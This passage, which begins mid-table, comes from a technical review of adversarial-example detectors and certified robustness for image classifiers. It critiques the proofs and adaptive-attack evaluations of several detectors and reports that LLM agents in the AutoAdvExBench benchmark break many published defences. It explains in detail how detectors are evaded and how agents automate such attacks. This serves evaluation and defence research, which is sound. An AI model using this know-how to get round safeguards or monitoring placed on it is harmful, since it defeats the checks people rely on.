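| 1.0 | 36.8% | 23.2% |
| 1.25 | 30.3% | 14.7% |
| 1.5 | 23.4% | 9.3% |
| 2.0 | 12.5% | 0% |

The HyCAS figures may be too high, so ordinary smoothing is the safer reference. Dhar and colleagues show that each block of the network at most doubles a distance, and state that any stack of blocks does the same. That doesn't follow, because two blocks that each double a distance can together quadruple it. Unless something else in the design prevents this, the certified radii are too large.

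The next table compares both with the robustness that the CIFAR-10 detectors imply. When a halved budget falls between radii, the table gives the accuracies at the nearest radius on either side.

| Detector | Halved l2 budget | Implied accuracy | HyCAS | Ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 0.85 | at least 90% | 37–44% | 23–32% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 1.35 | at least 43% | 23–30% | 9–15% |
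| Miller and colleagues | 1.45 | at least 75% | 23–30% | 9–15% |
| JTLA, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | 2.0 | at least 56% | 12.5% | 0% |
| JTLA, if preprocessing inflated its norms fourfold | 0.5 | at least 56% | 56.7% | 43.4% |

Most of the claims far exceed the certificates, but this doesn't refute them, because a certificate is only a lower bound on one model's robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the best classifiers withstand known attacks on about 85% of CIFAR-10 images, and ordinary randomized smoothing certifies about half as many. The 0% at a radius of 2 doesn't show that the classifier is weak either, because smoothing with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and 100,000 samples can't certify that far even if every sample gets the same label.

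Certificates can support a claim, however. If JTLA's true budget is about 1, its converted accuracy of 56% is close to what certified classifiers can guarantee. If HyCAS's certificates hold, a detector built from it would guarantee 56.7% accuracy at that budget. It would also label only 56.7% of clean photographs correctly, compared with at least 75% for JTLA.

For a comparison in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing with σ = 0.25 to MNIST and rejected every digit whose certified radius was below the budget. This rejected 4% of clean digits at a budget of 0.1, 8.5% at 0.3 and 22% at 0.5. Smoothing therefore certified about 78% of clean digits at a radius of 0.5, whether or not it labelled them correctly.

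At a budget of 1.0, the detector rejected 98% of the images, mostly because the test used only 512 noisy copies per image. That sample size limits the certified radius to about 0.55 at 99.9% confidence, whatever the digit.

Halving the budgets of the two MNIST l2 claims gives 2.1 for the LID detector and 4.45 for JTLA, both far larger than these certified radii. Even with 100,000 noisy copies of an image, certifying a radius of 4.45 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than the difference between a blank pixel and a fully inked one.

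### A detector that attacks its own input

Zhang and colleagues also propose certified detectors, which they define as detectors that reject every input within ε of a clean image if the classifier labels the two differently. These detectors may also reject clean images. For a network with a known L, rejecting every input whose certified radius is below ε meets the definition. A successfully attacked image lies within ε of its original, which the classifier labels differently, so its certified radius must be below ε.

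This guarantee covers every perturbation within the ball. In a test on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network built to have L = 1, the detector rejected 10.5% of clean images at an l2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

The rule requires a certified radius of ε, although ε/2 is enough to protect every clean image that the detector accepts and labels correctly. At a budget of 1.0, the detector would lose 58.5% of clean images with the smaller radius, instead of 95%. Requiring the full ε also stops attacks that start from images the detector would reject when clean. An operator may care about those attacks, but such images already count as failures in Tramèr's score.

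Ordinary networks have no useful limit L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each input. The detector runs a ten-step attack on the incoming image z, staying within ε of it, and ends at a point z′. Let q be the lead of z's predicted class, which becomes negative if another class overtakes it. The estimate and the test for rejection are

$$L'=\frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon},\qquad q(z)+q(z')\leq\sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon.$$

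Putting the first formula into the second gives

$$q(z)+q(z')\leq q(z)-q(z'),\quad\text{that is,}\quad q(z')\leq 0.$$

The estimate L′ cancels out. The detector rejects an image exactly when its own attack changes the label or produces a tie, which makes it a version of Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack.

The false-positive rate is therefore the share of clean images whose label a ten-step attack can change. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1 and an ordinarily trained network, it rises steeply with the budget:

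| l2 budget | Clean digits rejected | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 68% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 81% | 100% |

A second version, which also searches for a nearby point with a larger lead, gives almost the same rates. The 100% figure is for four standard attacks. At a budget of 3.0, the detector accepts only 19% of clean digits, so its robust accuracy with detection can't exceed 19%. The LID detector's published rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 99% at a budget of 4.2.

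The factor of two makes a large difference here. If the detector searched half as far, as in Tramèr's construction, it would lose 25.5% of clean digits at a budget of 3.0 instead of 81%. Its robust accuracy with detection could then approach 75%, if the search finds a label change whenever there is one.

At a budget of 0.5, the same detector rejects 92.7% of clean photographs on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 29.8% on an adversarially trained one. We would expect this drop if the detector's false-positive rate measures the classifier's lack of robustness.

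Zhang and colleagues also report that the detector both rejects and "formally certifies" 97% of successful attacks on MNIST at a budget of 1.0. An attacked image counts as certified if L′ is at least as large as a value computed from that image and its original. A deployed detector doesn't have the original, so it can't check this condition. The condition also covers only one attacked image at a time, whereas a certificate normally covers the whole ball.

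The share depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, it was 76.4% for a standard attack but 9% for one designed to give the wrong class a large lead, although the detector still rejected every example. A more thorough estimate of L′ raised the 9% to 98%. These percentages are not comparable with certified accuracy.

### What prime quantization proves

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that adversarial examples create "unavoidable geometric inconsistencies". Their detector compares an image's surroundings in the network's internal representation with its surroundings in a space of image copies whose pixel values have all been rounded to prime numbers.

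To round a pixel, the detector multiplies its value by a power of ten and drops any remaining decimals. A value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and the detector uses a secret bit to choose between 0.37 and 0.41. An attack should move the image's representation towards the wrong class while changing its rounded copy much less. The detector measures the mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances within one set of points with that within another.

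The results about single pixels are simple. A change too small to reach the nearest prime leaves the rounded value as it was. If the budget is larger than that, some allowed change alters the rounded value. A robust detector needs a statement about all perturbations η that change the classifier's label:

$$\exists\,\eta:\ T(x+\eta)\neq T(x)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \forall\,\eta\ \text{that change the label}:\ D(x+\eta)=\bot.$$

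Here T is the rounding and D is the detector. Kaul and colleagues prove the statement on the left. However, an attacker chooses the direction, and Kaul and colleagues note that not every direction needs to cross a prime.

The main theorem concerns the mismatch between the two spaces. For an attacked image, it gives the lower limit

$$\mathrm{GW}^2\geq 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(\gamma-D_{\mathcal K},\,0)^2.$$

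Here γ is the gap between the image's near and far neighbours in the network's space, θ is the share of those neighbours that are far, and D_𝒦 is the largest distance between the image's neighbours in the prime space. If D_𝒦 is at least γ, the formula implies only that a square is not negative.

With values scaled to 10,000, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding moves a whole CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.2 in l2. Distances in the prime space are then nearly the same as ordinary distances between photographs. Kaul and colleagues report a gap of 3.567 in one example, while the nearest photograph of another class is on average more than 8 away. Neighbours in the prime space are therefore probably further apart than the gap, so the limit may often be zero.

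Another theorem guarantees a difference of at least τ between clean and attacked images, but τ can be zero, and a simple threshold is guaranteed to separate them only when τ is positive. Kaul and colleagues argue that τ grows with the perturbation, under an assumption about how far perturbations move the network's representation. That assumption limits how large the average movement can be but not how small, so by itself it can't guarantee a separation. Because it concerns only an average, it also gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

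The deployed detector differs from the one in the theory. It feeds six measurements to a trained classifier, three from an image's nearest neighbours and three from its position relative to the whole dataset. The theorems cover only the nearest neighbours. With only the three nearest-neighbour measurements, the detector correctly classified roughly 63% to 76% of images across four attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% to 98% with all six.

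So the proofs don't cover every perturbation within a ball or guarantee an error rate at a stated budget. The accuracy figures include results for CIFAR-10 but not MNIST, and like those of earlier detectors, they depend on which attacks were tried. When Kaul and colleagues optimised attacks against the detector without giving the attacker the secret bits, its accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%.

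## Whether the adaptive attacks were strong enough

The false-negative rate under an attack is only a lower limit on the worst-case rate, and it can be far below that rate even when the attacker knows the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found this with Feinman's uncertainty test, which runs a network with different units switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. Their first attack took the detector into account, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, a false-negative rate of about 40%. They then changed the quantity that the attack minimised, and the new version fooled both the network and the same detector 98% of the time.

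### Why attacks on detectors fail

Carlini and Wagner blame the first failure on the gradients. The uncertainty score depends on the network's probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance the score against the length of the perturbation.

Gradients are also unreliable when a model's output jumps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changes which values are kept. The designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy at an l∞ budget of 8/255 for an adversarially trained version. An attack that averaged gradients over many nearby images reduced this to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

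The original tests of that classifier used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts from new points. Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Repetition matters even more when a defence makes random choices. The generative classifier by Li and colleagues mislabelled some unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time over repeated runs. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error.

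Detectors make attacks harder because fooling the classifier can make the image look more suspicious. Roth's noise test measures how far noise reduces the predicted class's lead over another class. Suppose noise reduces the lead for a clean image of a frog from 10 to 9, a statistic of 1, and the detector rejects anything above 3. An attack that stops at the smallest successful perturbation might produce a "ship" with a lead of only 0.5, which noise turns back into a "frog" with a lead of 4, for a statistic of 4.5. An attack that maximises the classifier's error might produce a lead of 40 that noise cuts to 25, for a statistic of 15. The detector rejects both, but it would accept a "ship" whose lead fell from 10 to 9.

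Roth and colleagues had tried an attack that allowed for noise, but it still produced overconfident examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for adversarial examples whose class scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. Their attack reduced the detection rate at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 71.4% to 17%, and to 0% once it also allowed for noise. Roth's claim was the only CIFAR-10 claim in the 2022 survey that passed the plausibility check, so passing that check doesn't show that a detector works.

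On a ten-class dataset, a test can also miss failures by targeting only one of the nine wrong labels for each image. If an attack succeeds on 10% of images for each wrong label, trying all nine would succeed on between 10% and 90% of images, depending on how much the successes overlap.

### JTLA's attack

JTLA's adaptive attack took plenty of steps. Its main weaknesses are in when it stops and what it minimises.

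The search selects the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, even if JTLA would reject the result, and leaves the rest of the budget unused. Examples that barely change the label may also have neighbours from both classes, a mixture that is unusual for either class.

The objective also only loosely matches what evading JTLA requires, because it adds up the neighbours from all layers while JTLA tests each layer. On MNIST, JTLA uses five layers with 37 neighbours each. If all neighbours in four layers come from the target class and all those in the fifth come from the true class, the totals favour the attacker 148 to 37, but the fifth layer would still look very unusual for the target class.

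The attack can also overshoot. In the raw pixels, perhaps only 20% of a natural ship's neighbours are ships, but the objective rewards raising that share to 100%. JTLA's statistic for that layer would then be about 60, whereas a typical ship scores near zero. JTLA might still accept the image, because its final score also depends on the other classes, but nothing steers the attack towards the normal mixture of neighbours. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective inconsistent if even a perfect optimiser could reach its best value without a successful attack, and JTLA's objective seems inconsistent in this sense.

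Raghuram and colleagues also describe an untargeted version of the attack, which accepts neighbours from any wrong class, but they tried only one target class per image.

The attacker's partial knowledge of the detector is probably a smaller problem. Carlini and Wagner attacked Grosse's detector on MNIST without access to its parameters, by training a copy on separate data and attacking the copy. The resulting examples fooled the original detector 98% of the time, but required perturbations more than twice as large as with full access.

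The variant matters more, because the attack targeted the Fisher version of JTLA, not aK-LPE. Tramèr doesn't say which variant had the FNR of at most 5% at a norm of 8.9, but it is much more likely to be aK-LPE, since the Fisher version was weakest at large norms. If so, the low rate was measured on examples designed to fool a different scoring rule. For CIFAR-10, the published descriptions don't make clear which variant the 19% refers to.

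Under this adaptive attack, Roth's detector had higher average precision than JTLA on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced Roth's detector to a 0% detection rate on CIFAR-10. The attack used to compare the detectors was never meant to evade Roth's statistic, so the good score isn't surprising, and the comparison doesn't rank the detectors by robustness.

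A smaller problem is that the paper lists a step size of 0.05 for PGD, one of its standard attacks, at a budget of 1/255. That step is almost 13 times the budget. If both numbers use the same pixel scale, nearly every step pushes each pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, and the search skips the values in between. This affects the comparison on PGD but not the adaptive rates.

### What happened when others tested detectors

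Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, drawn from the first seven detector papers they knew of, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was running. For example, a detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% of attacks with the stronger CW method, while wrongly rejecting 28% of clean images.

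Against attackers with full knowledge, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner considered Feinman's uncertainty test the only method "not completely broken". It made attackers use perturbations about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

They also warned against relying on MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, but it came from the blank borders of MNIST images, where the pixels of natural digits are almost always zero and standard attacks leave faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Feinman's density test increased the average l2 distance attacks needed on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.81, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time.

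Carlini and Wagner think the density test helped on MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features. JTLA also relies on nearest neighbours, so some of its MNIST result may be real. Even so, the 8.9 at which JTLA reportedly stops attackers is far above the density test's 3.81, if both numbers are on the same pixel scale.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, and circumvented all of them, although almost every paper had included an adaptive attack. They reported results for every defence they had selected, so they didn't pick out the failures afterwards. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth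 didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. The original designers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Most of the thirteen had been tested with an adaptive attack, so surviving such a test in its own paper is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

Seven of the 14 detectors in the 2022 survey appear in the 2017 or 2020 study. The survey includes two of these, by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Yu and colleagues, for their ImageNet results. The table covers the survey's MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors. A 2018 study circumvented seven of nine defences from one conference, including the LID detector. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes that study in its history of broken defences.

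| Detector | Study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 2017 | Evaded every time on MNIST, with perturbations 10% longer |
| Feinman and colleagues | 2017 | Density test useless on CIFAR-10; uncertainty test evaded 98% of the time |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | 2018 | Circumvented |
| Roth and colleagues | 2020 | Detection rate reduced to 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 2020 | Circumvented |
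| Yin and colleagues | 2020 | Circumvented |
| Lee; Miller; Ma and Liu; JTLA | None of the three | No result |

Breaking a detector in one setting doesn't always refute the exact claim in the survey. Carlini and Wagner measured Grosse's detector in l2, while the survey lists an l∞ claim. They also tested Feinman's two measures separately, although the original code combines them. The result for Roth's detector does use the survey's dataset, norm and budget.

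The four detectors in the last row may have been tested elsewhere. Vashagh and Razavi-Far partly tested Lee's detector by attacking a simplified version of it. Tramèr ran no new attack on JTLA for the 2022 survey.

### Combining attacks and norms

More recent detector papers often optimise attacks against the classifier and detector together, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did. Separate rates for several attacks can still understate the risk, because a real attacker can try them all and keep whichever works. If every rate counts the same images, the combined rate satisfies

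$$\max_j \text{FNR}_j\leq \text{FNR}_{\text{any}}\leq \min\Big(1,\sum_j\text{FNR}_j\Big).$$

Three attacks that each get past a detector on 19% of images could together succeed on between 19% and 57% of them. A paper can remove this uncertainty by counting an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

Changing an attack's norm can matter more than changing its optimiser. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did about equally well against three l∞ methods but failed almost every time against a larger l2 attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists the same weakness for adversarially trained classifiers, whose robustness doesn't carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that for some tasks a classifier must give up robustness to one kind of perturbation to gain it against another. Tramèr's reduction extends that trade-off to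 detectors, so a good l2 rate doesn't guarantee a good l∞ rate.

### Whether AI agents can repeat the tests

Few researchers want to spend weeks breaking one more defence, and a single break seldom counts as a contribution worth publishing in a journal. AI agents could make such tests routine. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers and tested language models on writing attacks against them. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half the defence's accuracy on clean images, with an l∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

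The best single model in the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of the 51 defences. Much of the difficulty was in the software. The model got 31 defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients from 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and an iterative attack work on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time on 24 simplified defences written as exercises.

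In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These results are from 2025, and newer models would very likely do better.

An agent's failure to break a defence is much less informative than a success. In the benchmark, the best attack on the detector by Yu and colleagues lowered its accuracy only from 49.1% to 36.4%, which didn't count as a break, although human researchers had circumvented the same method in 2020. Several models reduced the accuracy of BAARD, a rejection-based defence, from 94.1% to zero. But Carlini and colleagues caution that even a success isn't a definitive break, because they may have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it.

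In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This is still a good reason not to rely on one fixed attack program. It applies less well to an agent that can read a detector's code, try an attack and revise it. Two of the 2020 researchers later helped build the benchmark.

JTLA isn't among the benchmark's 46 papers, and the benchmark's l∞ budgets wouldn't directly test JTLA's l2 claims. But JTLA's code is public, so a person or an agent could run the missing test, an attack on aK-LPE that uses the whole budget and counts an image as a success only if it is both accepted and mislabelled.

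### What a credible evaluation would report

No finite set of attacks proves that a detector or an adversarially trained classifier is robust, so critics can always ask for one more. People trust the classifiers' robustness figures more because independent groups have spent years trying to lower them. A new detector can't have that history, but its designers can make a weak evaluation easier to spot.

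Detector designers can start by stating the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. For each budget, they should try every wrong class, restart the search, and report the share of images on which at least one attack produced a wrong label that the detector accepted. Each version of the detector needs its own attack. Carlini and Wagner ask for the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, whereas the JTLA rates in the survey allow false-positive rates of up to 20%. They also ask for source code, which the designers of seven of the ten methods they tested had not released.

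Evaluators should then increase the budget until a strong enough attack must succeed. On MNIST at an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so if a classifier still scores well above 11%, the attack missed adversarial examples that must exist. Detectors can reject the grey square, so they need a different test, such as replacing a digit with the nearest natural digit of another class. If this simple substitution gets past a detector more often than the adaptive attack does at the same budget, the adaptive attack was too weak to support the claimed rate.
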